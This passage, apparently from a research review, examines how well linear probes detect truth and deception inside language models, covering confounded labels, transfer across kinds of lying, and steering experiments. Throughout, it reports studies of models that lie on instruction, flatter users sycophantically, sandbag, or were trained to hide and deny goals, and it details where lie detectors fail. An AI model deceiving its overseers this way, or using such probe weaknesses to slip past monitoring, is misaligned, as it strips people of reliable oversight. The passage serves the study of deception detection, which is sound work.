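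Some alternatives are harder than others to rule out by collecting more data. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that nearly coincide with truth on the usual datasets, including "true and easily verified online" and "true and commonly believed". Researchers can correctly label only the statements they can check, so the training data will contain few truths that are hard to verify, even though a truth probe would be most useful for statements of that kind.

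Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method behind Roger's 20 truth directions, avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need labels, but its loss is no more specific to truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve a perfect CCS loss. Let *g* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set *p*⁺ = *g* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *g*. The two probabilities add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof doesn't show that training finds such a probe or that it can be linear.

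Farquhar and colleagues showed that training can find detectors that track something other than their intended target. They used CCS on the language model Chinchilla-70B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, again chosen at random. CCS then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

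Another experiment used a less obvious distraction, with short texts to classify by topic. In the prompt, Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, while still doing well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

"Alice's opinion" is only one interpretation of what the probe detects in the second experiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it might instead detect whether the word Alice gives as her verdict matches the "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt. Ordinary logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments, because the distracting properties didn't coincide with the labels. Labels can therefore rule out every alternative except those that always agree with them.

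### Statements that are neither true nor false

A two-class probe must label every statement true or false, or score it somewhere between the two. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested such probes on statements that are neither, like "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are invented. In experiments on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even though a statistical check allowed them to abstain on unusual cases.

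Probes trained with "neither" as a third class did much better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the direction separating true statements from the rest was not the opposite of the direction separating false statements from the rest. They conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as two ends of a single line.

The invented names make this harder to interpret, because statements about Staakess lack a truth value and also contain strings the model has probably never seen. A probe for "neither" could be detecting unfamiliar names. Those names could also set the statements apart as a group, which could be enough to keep the true and false directions from being opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further checks as stand-ins for what a model doesn't know.

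In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added statements about well-known fictional things, such as Bikini Bottom, a city in a children's cartoon. They then trained new truth probes with some of the fictional or invented statements relabelled as true. Of the real truths that the original probes had accepted, the new probes rejected under 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions. So two probes can agree on nearly all ordinary truths even if they were trained with opposite labels for an invented city. A test that contains only ordinary truths would hardly distinguish them.

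The models' own answers were far less stable. When Dies and colleagues put 100 invented statements in the prompt before asking about a true one, the typical model stopped agreeing with about half of the true statements about cities. A stable probe therefore does not guarantee that the model's answers will be stable.

### Other things a deception label could mean

Even more properties are closely associated with deception than with truth. The table lists five that often accompany it in training data, with cases that would distinguish each one from deception.

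| Property | Present without deception | Absent despite deception |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | An honest mistake | A true but misleading statement |
| Instruction to lie | The model ignores the instruction and answers honestly | The model lies without an instruction |
| Role-play | The model plays an honest character | The model lies in its own voice |
| Expected answer | The task calls for the truth and the model gives it | The task calls for the truth and the model lies |
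| Unusual text | A sincere sentence full of rare words | A lie in everyday language |

Truth probes are not enough to detect deception, because a model can mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably did this. Labels that count false answers as lies can also be wrong, because a false answer is a lie only if the model believes something else. *Did you lie*, a 2026 evaluation of lie detectors, found that most existing models trained to lie don't verifiably meet that condition.

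The Goldowsky-Dill probe could not have learned to detect falsehood from its training data, because both classes contain the same true statements. But the labels record only which instruction the model was given, so the probe could be detecting certain words in the prompt or the role of a dishonest person instead of an intention to deceive.

When models write their own answers, Jayabahu gives a formula for how often "had an instruction to lie" agrees with "lied". On trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions,

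agreement = ½ [(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₗ]

where *d*ₕ is the share of lies under the honest instruction and *d*ₗ the share under the deceptive one. In the game, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the first and 68.8% under the second, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of trials. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time. Its labels agreed on 100% of trials, so no probe trained on them could separate the instruction from the lie.

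Jayabahu also tried a version of the Goldowsky-Dill recipe with inserted answers that named no value and so couldn't be false. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials with new wordings. A probe can therefore score high on this task even when there are no lies to detect.

To check whether such probes track actual lying, Jayabahu wrote the instructions to Gemma-2-9B in five ways, training each probe on four wordings and testing it on the fifth. He tested whether the probe scored trials where the model obeyed the instruction to lie higher than trials where it disobeyed. Only two wordings produced enough of both kinds of trial. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so the second probe usually scored honest answers higher than lies.

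When a model follows instructions reliably, this check takes many trials or is impossible. If the two labels agree on 99% of trials, a researcher needs about 2,500 trials to expect 25 disagreements. Qwen2.5-14B lied on all 1,490 trials where it was told to, so those trials had no honest answers to compare.

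## Does one honesty detector work across different kinds of lying?

A useful deception detector would catch lies unlike those in its training data. Testing it on such lies also helps show what it tracks, because a property that accompanies one kind of lie, such as an instruction to deceive, may be absent from another. How much researchers learn from the test depends on what changes between training and testing. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography also perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies came from the same role-play template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

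### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues changed much more than the topic in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for five kinds of true and false statement:

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
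| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the truth is not wrong | Telling a jury the truth is wrong |

They also used three existing tests of deception (insider trading, sandbagging and Roleplaying) and built two new sets of lies.

For the set they call sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a message from a user who claimed to be an expert and named an answer. If the user named a different answer and the model switched to it, the new answer counted as a lie. The model did this 8.5% of the time. In the honest comparison cases, the user named the answer the model had originally given, and the model repeated it. The model agrees with the user in both the lying and honest cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

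In the other set, expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers insert a true or false statement as its reply. Because the user expects a falsehood, Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of statement also did well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of statement. But a probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that narrow training can fail to find them.

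The labels for expectation-inverted lying are the exact reverse of factual truth, which helps explain the results. An AUROC of 0.55 for these labels is an AUROC of 0.45 for truth, so the ordinary truth probes barely distinguish true statements from false ones when the model is prompted to be dishonest. A probe trained on this set learns to label true statements as lies. On ordinary statements, it would have an AUROC close to 0 if it tracked only factual truth, and close to 1 if it tracked whether a statement complied with the prompt.

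The lies in the sycophantic set are exactly the cases where the user's suggestion differed from the model's first answer, so a probe could separate the classes by detecting that difference instead of the lie. This is another case of what Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on cases where the model rejected the suggestion would show which it detects. Some of the switches may also have been sincere, because a model unsure of its answer could reasonably defer to a professor, and the model did switch more often when it was less confident. The results were similar when Ying and colleagues kept only questions on which the model had been confident, or had been right. This makes sincere switching a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it.

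### Which probes transfer?

The angles between these probes poorly predicted which ones would transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs, including some that transferred almost perfectly. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, while a probe trained on sycophantic lying had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional ones. Across all pairs of training and test sets, ordinary cosine similarity predicted AUROC with an *R*² of 0.56, compared with 0.98 for Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which compares the probes' scores instead of their weights.

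Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, seemed to separate sycophantic lying from other falsehoods. Truth probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

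However, the researchers trained separate probes for each version of a model, so part of the change could come from the probes. In two pairs of Qwen models, the similarity between probes fell after post-training only when they used a stronger penalty on the probes' weights, so these results are weaker evidence that the models changed.

### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues used INLP to find five orthogonal directions that work on all the sets, then removed these shared directions and found others that mostly work on only one set. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. Ying and colleagues take these results as evidence that both general and specific directions exist. But their procedure makes specific directions likely, since it first removes whatever works on several sets. A remaining direction could represent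 a special kind of truth, or it could pick up how a language model worded the false statements in that set. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated statements may contain such quirks.

Ying and colleagues also used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time, then trained new probes on the others. Each new probe still worked perfectly on its own kind but stopped transferring to some of the other kinds. In a simple additive model fitted to the pattern of losses, directions shared by three to six sets played the largest role, rather than one direction shared by all.

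Another experiment tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. Ying and colleagues added each direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on 1,024 factual questions and measured the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type. On average, the specific directions increased this difference by 0.05, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, changing the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% and 7%. The specific directions also had an advantage because the questions were factual and most of those directions came from sets of factual statements. The specific direction for sycophantic lying reduced the difference even more than the general one did.

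Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that perhaps only the specific directions influence the output. This could explain why the general direction can detect lies without improving answers.

### A separate probe for each kind of lie

Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception takes several forms and that developers should choose a probe to match the form that concerns them most. They trained 2,000 versions of the Goldowsky-Dill probe on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the other three factors each accounted for less than 3%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

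The design of the probe makes this result less surprising. Both classes contain the same statements, so changing the statements affects both alike, whereas changing the instructions changes the contrast that the probe learns. Natarajan and colleagues take the result as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but probes that detected the wording of the instructions would give much the same result.

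They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 | Taken from earlier work |
| Best single probe | 0.721 | Best average on 50 examples from each of three datasets |
| Matched probes | 0.797 | Best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results |

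Most of the improvement comes from a few datasets. On the part of MASK where the standard probe scored 0.374, a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. On a dataset where the prompt tells the model to lie outright, the best matched probe improved the score only from 0.984 to 0.985.

The figure of 0.797 overstates what a developer could expect, because choosing the best of many results also selects for luck. If 16 probes were equally good and each measured AUROC had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest would exceed the true value by about 0.05 on average. The real errors are probably correlated because the probes score the same examples, which would make the bias smaller.

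Natarajan and colleagues checked how much of the advantage was luck. They chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it was again the best 45% of the time. A randomly chosen probe would have been the best 6.25% of the time. So the differences between the probes are partly real, but choosing a probe this way requires labelled lies from the same dataset.

In another check that didn't need such labels, Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each type of deception and tested whether the probe written for that type did best on it. The matched probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the standard probe in 12. On some datasets, many other probes also did well.

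The probes' scores also suggest that there are fewer signals than types of deception. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues therefore acknowledge that their probes may partly detect a shared signal.

### A few components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars looked for the information a probe needs to detect new kinds of lie. Their Roleplaying probes did this much better when restricted to a few principal components, the main axes along which the activations vary. A greedy search chose these from the top 100, at each step adding the component that most improved the AUROC on the new kind of lie. It stopped after an average of 15 components for reports about insider trading, 8 for later denials of insider trading, and 14 for sandbagging.

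The search used labels from the new data to choose the components, but the probe's weights on them came only from Roleplaying. On reports about insider trading, this restricted probe had an AUROC of 0.929, almost as high as the 0.936 for a probe trained directly on those reports. So the Roleplaying activations contained the information needed to detect lying in these reports, but training on Roleplaying alone didn't isolate it.

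Yoo and Skapars found that the original probe's most heavily weighted components transferred poorly. They also tried the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on the new data. These worked well for reports about insider trading but did worse than chance on sandbagging. A component can separate the new classes well and still get the wrong weight from Roleplaying, for example if it points in the opposite direction there.

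A better method was to ask a language model to describe each component and judge whether it would generalise. This selected 19 components without using the new data. They raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

The components listed by Yoo and Skapars give little evidence of a common set across the three tests. No component appears in all three selections, and the two insider-trading tests share none. Five components appear in two selections, and about four would in random selections of the same sizes. This limited overlap isn't good evidence for separate signals either, because a greedy search returns only one selection, and many others may work about equally well.

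### One signal or several?

These results, including the success of a jointly trained probe, have two possible explanations. The model might have one general honesty signal, which narrow training misses because other clues are easier to use. Or it might have several signals, each for a particular kind of lie, which joint training adds together.

Suppose a researcher has examples of flattering lies and boastful lies, each with honest answers for comparison, and the activations have two coordinates. In a network with separate signals, one coordinate responds only to flattering lies and the other only to boastful ones. In a network with a shared signal, the first coordinate responds to every lie, and the second tracks how confident the tone is. Confidence is low in the flattering lies and high in the honest answers compared with them, while for the boastful lies it is the other way round.

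| | Separate signals | Shared signal |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering lies | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Honest answers for comparison | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Boastful lies | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Honest answers for comparison | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Probe trained on flattery | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probe trained on boasting | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Probe trained on both | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

In both networks, a probe trained on one kind of lie gives every example of the other kind a score of 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. A probe trained on both kinds classifies every example correctly. This is an extreme version of what Ying and colleagues found, and it occurs whether or not the network has a general signal. The two arrangements of points differ only by a 45-degree rotation and a change of scale, so no linear probe trained and tested on these two kinds of lie can distinguish the networks.

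Adding separate signals works well when activations have thousands of dimensions. If *w*ᴬ detects one kind of lie and *w*ᴮ detects another, their sum gives the score

(*w*ᴬ + *w*ᴮ) · *h* = *w*ᴬ · *h* + *w*ᴮ · *h*

The two detectors don't interfere with each other as long as *w*ᴮ · *h* barely varies among examples of the first kind and *w*ᴬ · *h* barely varies among examples of the second. The same is true for ten kinds of lie, provided the total interference stays small.

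Finding several orthogonal general directions doesn't settle the question either. If a network stored five copies of each specific signal in separate coordinates, a researcher could build five orthogonal general probes, each combining one copy of every signal.

The researcher could distinguish the two networks by training the joint probe on flattery and boasting, then testing it on a third kind of lie, one that conceals a mistake. In the network with separate signals, these lies differ from the honest answers only along a third coordinate, which the probe doesn't use, so its AUROC is 0.5. In the network with a shared signal, the first coordinate also responds to these lies, so the probe detects them.

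Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples of the kinds of lying it was trained on, so its success doesn't show whether it would work on other kinds. A more informative test is to train a probe on all the kinds but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each kind.

Even this test can mislead. A probe could succeed because the kind of lying left out shares a prompt template with the training sets, or a specific signal with one of them. A probe could also fail even if the model had a general signal, because all the training sets shared another clue that was easier to learn. If the model has a general signal, transfer should improve as the training sets become more varied in the properties that could be mistaken for lying.

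### Tests on kinds of lie left out of training

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran tests of this type in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They built on Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, which groups lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. They then tested the probes on four sets from Liars' Bench:

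- In Convincing Game, the model follows an instruction to persuade the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human.
- In Gender Secret, training has taught the model to assume the user's gender and to deny knowing it.
- In Harm-Pressure Choice, the model gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects in a harmful context.
- In Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

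The table gives the AUROCs of logistic regressions on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Each cell has the results for two layers, 20% and 66% of the way through the network.

| Test set | Trained on DolusChat | Trained on the test set's own kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

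The DolusChat probes average 0.47, and the probes trained on the same kind of lie average 0.93. The comparison is not quite fair, because the second group read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. But a DolusChat probe that read them at the same point averaged only 0.41. So the activations contained a signal for each kind of lie, but training on DolusChat didn't produce a probe that detected it.

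The probe that scores 0.14 and 0.13 is detecting a difference but ranking it backwards, since reversing it would give 0.86 and 0.87. It may be responding to behaviour that breaks the model's rules. Lying breaks them in ordinary conversation, but when the subject is dangerous, denying knowledge may be closer to what safety training encourages, and an honest admission may be the violation. *Did you lie* reports mistakes in the labels of the harm-pressure data, but random mistakes would not explain such low scores, because they would push the scores towards 0.5. They would also make it harder for any probe to reach 0.95.

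Training on a mixture of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions was not the best option on any of the four sets. If a general signal were easy to isolate by varying the lies, the mixture should have helped. But this is only weak evidence against such a signal, because all three types came from the same dataset and Moustafa and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

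Lies can also come from either a prompt or training. *Did you lie* compares the two. For the trained lies, it uses models that researchers had trained to hide a goal or a belief and whose written reasoning showed that they knew about it. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained lies for probes made with the Goldowsky-Dill recipe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for probes that read the answer to "did you lie?"

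Part of this fall comes from the choice of threshold. Both types of probe still had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so they often ranked lies above honest answers even when both were on the same side of the threshold. The more varied instructions in the training sets from Natarajan and colleagues didn't improve the Goldowsky-Dill recipe on prompted lies. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.81 with those sets, compared with 0.84 for the original.

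In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer from a larger and more varied training set. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes to detect statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. They tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. In one test, where models developed in China gave false answers to politically sensitive questions, all four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

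Another test used eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from the same research as *Did you lie*. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models, but 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 on the other three. The model with the AUROC of 0.63 was supposed to underperform deliberately in mathematics, and Hollinsworth and colleagues give evidence that it may not have believed it had this goal when it denied having it.

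These results favour a general signal, but that signal may be the model's readiness to admit a lie when someone asks. The probes read activations after a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?". Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured, without a probe, how likely the model was to answer with an admission. On the models with hidden goals, this likelihood had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most flexible probe. A model might not work out whether it had lied until it was asked, and it might use different information for each kind of lie. Two of the four types of probe can combine information from many tokens and layers, so their success doesn't imply that any single direction is general.

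von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence for a single general direction in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed true and false answers after the same character's prompt, so that a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart. On Llama-3.3-70B, this reduced the Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of the "did you lie?" probe from 0.901 to 0.328.

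Researchers suspected that many probes confuse honesty with obedience. To test this, they asked the model simple questions with a formatting instruction and supplied two answers: a correct one that broke the instruction and an incorrect one that followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.170.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, a logistic regression at a single layer, on simple facts about cities, Spanish translations and chemical symbols. Some of the training prompts told the model to give the wrong answer, so obeying the prompt did not always mean telling the truth. The training data included no characters, but the probe scored 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. It scored at least 0.900 on all three models. The single direction therefore worked in a setting left out of training,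 although every lie in the test was a false factual statement.

This direction can't be general in Ying and colleagues' sense, because the two groups give some of the same behaviour opposite labels. When a prompt asks for dishonesty and the model states a fact, von Klinski and colleagues call the statement honest, while Ying and colleagues call it a lie. Both groups found linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B that fit their own labels well. Researchers therefore have to decide whether such a statement counts as a lie before they ask whether one detector works for every kind of lie.

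## Can changing the activations show which direction the model uses?

When many detectors are equally accurate, researchers can change the activations along a candidate direction while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. This gives evidence that accuracy can't, but it still may not identify which direction the model uses, because many different changes to the activations can have the same effect on behaviour.

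### Steering and ablation

Researchers mostly use two interventions. In steering, they choose a layer, add a multiple of a direction *v* to the activation, and let the remaining layers run as usual:

*h*′ = *h* + *av*

In ablation, researchers subtract the activation's component along a direction *ŵ* of length 1. One round of INLP does the same subtraction, but ablation does it inside the running model, often at every layer and token.

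Let *z* be a number that summarises the output, such as the log-odds that the model refuses a request. Let *r* be the gradient of *z*, which lists how much *z* changes per unit change in each number of the activation. For small changes, steering changes *z* by about

*a*(*r* · *v*)

and ablation changes it by about

−(*h* · *ŵ*)(*r* · *ŵ*)

A steering effect shows that later layers respond to changing activations along *v*, although activations may never change that way when the model runs normally. An ablation effect also requires the normal activation to have a component along *ŵ*, so it is better evidence that the model uses something in that direction. That component may include more than the concept, such as a constant offset present for every text.

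In the earlier example with deceptive answers at (1, 1) and honest ones at (−1, −1), suppose later layers use only the first coordinate, so *r* = (1, 0). Then neither steering along (0, 1) nor ablating it has any effect, which counts against the probe (0, 1), even though it was just as accurate as (1, 0). But these interventions don't distinguish (1, 0) from the mean difference, (1, 1), because adding either direction has the same effect on *z*, and ablating either removes the whole signal.

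An ablation that leaves the behaviour unchanged can also mislead. Suppose later layers add the two coordinates and the model lies whenever the sum is positive. Ablating (1, 0) lowers the sum for a deceptive answer from 2 to 1, so the model still lies. Ablating (0, 1) has the same effect. Each direction looks unused when tested alone, although together they determine the behaviour.

### Probing and steering at the same side effect

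A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so a fair comparison of two directions has to control for strength. Sadeghi and Becker did this for the family of directions described earlier, which turns from a form of Fisher's discriminant towards the mean difference as *λ* grows. They steered with each direction at several strengths and measured the side effect on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia:

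*K* = average over sentences of Σ *p*₀ log(*p*₀ / *p*₁)

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of each possible next token without and with steering, and the sum runs over all tokens. *K* is 0 if steering changes none of these probabilities. They then compared the directions at steering strengths that gave the same *K*.

For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of a true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the model received the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

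The best probe and the best steering direction were different for both concepts in all three models. Probing worked best when *λ* was close to *τ*, the average within-class variance per dimension, or a few times larger. Steering worked best when *λ* was between 10*τ* and 316*τ*, which gives directions closer to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker also tested ten layers of each model, and the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference had almost no steering effect.

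The size of the gap depends on the texts. In the main experiment, the texts used to compute the directions differed from the steering prompts. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with the same format for both. The table gives the steering effect of the direction at *λ* = *τ*, as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept and model | Different texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|
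| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 54% |

The 130% figure mainly reflects a weaker mean difference, whose effect on truthfulness in Gemma fell by two thirds with matched texts. Even in that case, the best *λ* for steering was larger than the best *λ* for probing.

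A simple formula predicts much of the pattern. It assumes that only the part of the push along the mean difference affects the behaviour, so a direction's effect depends on its cosine with the mean difference and on how strongly one can push before the side effect reaches its allowed limit. Across the family, the predicted effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured ones, although the predicted effects were often too low for Gemma. A probe's direction may therefore steer the model only because it partly overlaps with the mean difference. In that case, successful steering wouldn't show that later layers weight the activations as the probe does.

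The mean difference isn't necessarily the direction that later layers use, either. Suppose *r* = (1, 1), so the behaviour depends equally on both coordinates, but adding *v* to the activations has a side effect on neutral text of 4*v*₁² + *v*₂². The steering direction that changes the behaviour most for a given side effect is then (1, 4), because pushing along the second coordinate has a smaller side effect than pushing equally far along the first. The best steering direction therefore depends on which side effects the researcher counts.

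### Carrying directions between models

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether directions from one model work in another. They used neutral text to fit linear maps that predict one model's activations from the other's. A steering vector is a change in the activations, so they passed it through the map from model A to model B:

*v*ᴮ = *M*(A→B) *v*ᴬ

A probe is a rule for scoring activations, so it needs the reverse map, which converts B's activations into estimates of A's. Applying A's probe to those estimates is equivalent to using this probe in B:

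*w*ᴮ = *M*(B→A)ᵀ *w*ᴬ

Three models give six ordered pairs, so testing two concepts gives 12 comparisons. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the second model's own mean difference. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the share of steering effect kept was smaller than the share of above-chance AUROC kept.

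This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is limited. AUROC levels off near 1, so it overstates how well the probes did. When Sadeghi and Becker converted it to the separation between classes, the probes kept 65% to 79% of that separation and had the advantage in nine comparisons. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors.

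For a third concept, "unknown", Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Qwen's vector, carried into Gemma, had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own vector, but it still raised the rate of "I don't know" by 7 percentage points on questions that Gemma had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Gemma's own vector raised it by 18 points, and a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 1. So two vectors that point partly in opposite directions can push behaviour the same way.

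### Are different steering vectors interchangeable?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can never single out one direction. Let *J* be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the activation on the logits, the model's raw scores for every possible next token. Steering with *v* changes the logits by about *aJv*. The null space of *J* contains every vector *v*₀ for which *Jv*₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to *v* makes no difference, because

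*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*

If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as *v*.

In one experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared two vectors for each of five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One was the mean difference, and the other was the first principal component, the axis along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Classifiers then rated the text that the models wrote when steered with each vector. The average ratings differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations for every trait and model, and Venkatesh and Kurapath concluded that the vectors had equivalent effects.

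These figures compare the two vectors with each other, not with an unsteered model, so two vectors that had no effect would also pass. The signs of the cosines make it a serious possibility that neither had much effect. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method could have returned the opposite vector, which should push the trait the other way. If the vectors strongly changed the ratings, some of the ten comparisons should therefore have shown large differences. A simpler explanation is that the effect was too weak for the classifiers to detect.

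A small average difference doesn't show that the vectors are equivalent, either. With 100 ratings per vector, the standard error of this measure is about 0.14, so an observed difference of 0.19 is compatible with a true difference above 0.4. The average would also be zero if one vector made half the answers more polite and the other half less polite.

In a second experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors at right angles to the mean difference, and the ratings again changed little. But these random vectors had length 1, and Sadeghi and Becker report that activations in the middle of the same Llama model have a length of about 10. If the steering vector had length 5, for example, adding a random vector of length 1 would turn it by only 11 degrees. In a further test on different kinds of prompts, the difference in ratings reached about 0.7 standard deviations for two of the traits.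 Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier ratings, but noise increases the standard deviation, which should make this number smaller.

They also tested a random vector as long as the steering vector *v*, and measured the distance between logits. The first column of numbers shows how far *v* moved the logits, and the second shows how much further they moved when the random vector was added. The third shows the distance between the logits after steering with *v* and the logits after steering with a random vector instead.

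| Model and trait | Steering with *v* | Adding the random vector | Replacing *v* | √(*b*² + *c*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, formality | 119 | 64 | 137 | 135 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 227 | 239 |
| Qwen, formality | 44 | 41 | 58 | 60 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 166 | 164 |

If the random vectors lay in the null space, the numbers in the second column would be close to zero, but in Qwen they are about as large as those in the first. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a random vector changed the logits less than replacing *v* with one, which we would expect even without a null space. If *v* moves the logits by *b* and a random vector moves them by *c* at right angles, replacing one with the other changes them by √(*b*² + *c*²), which nearly matches the measured distances.

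The null-space argument is valid as algebra, but *J* has many more rows than columns, so its shape doesn't guarantee a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and find about 60 substantial axes among Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But activations from 200 prompts can't vary along more than 199 axes, even if the network uses all 4,096 dimensions. Pushing activations along a direction can also change the output even if they don't vary along it across the prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation make up the null space.

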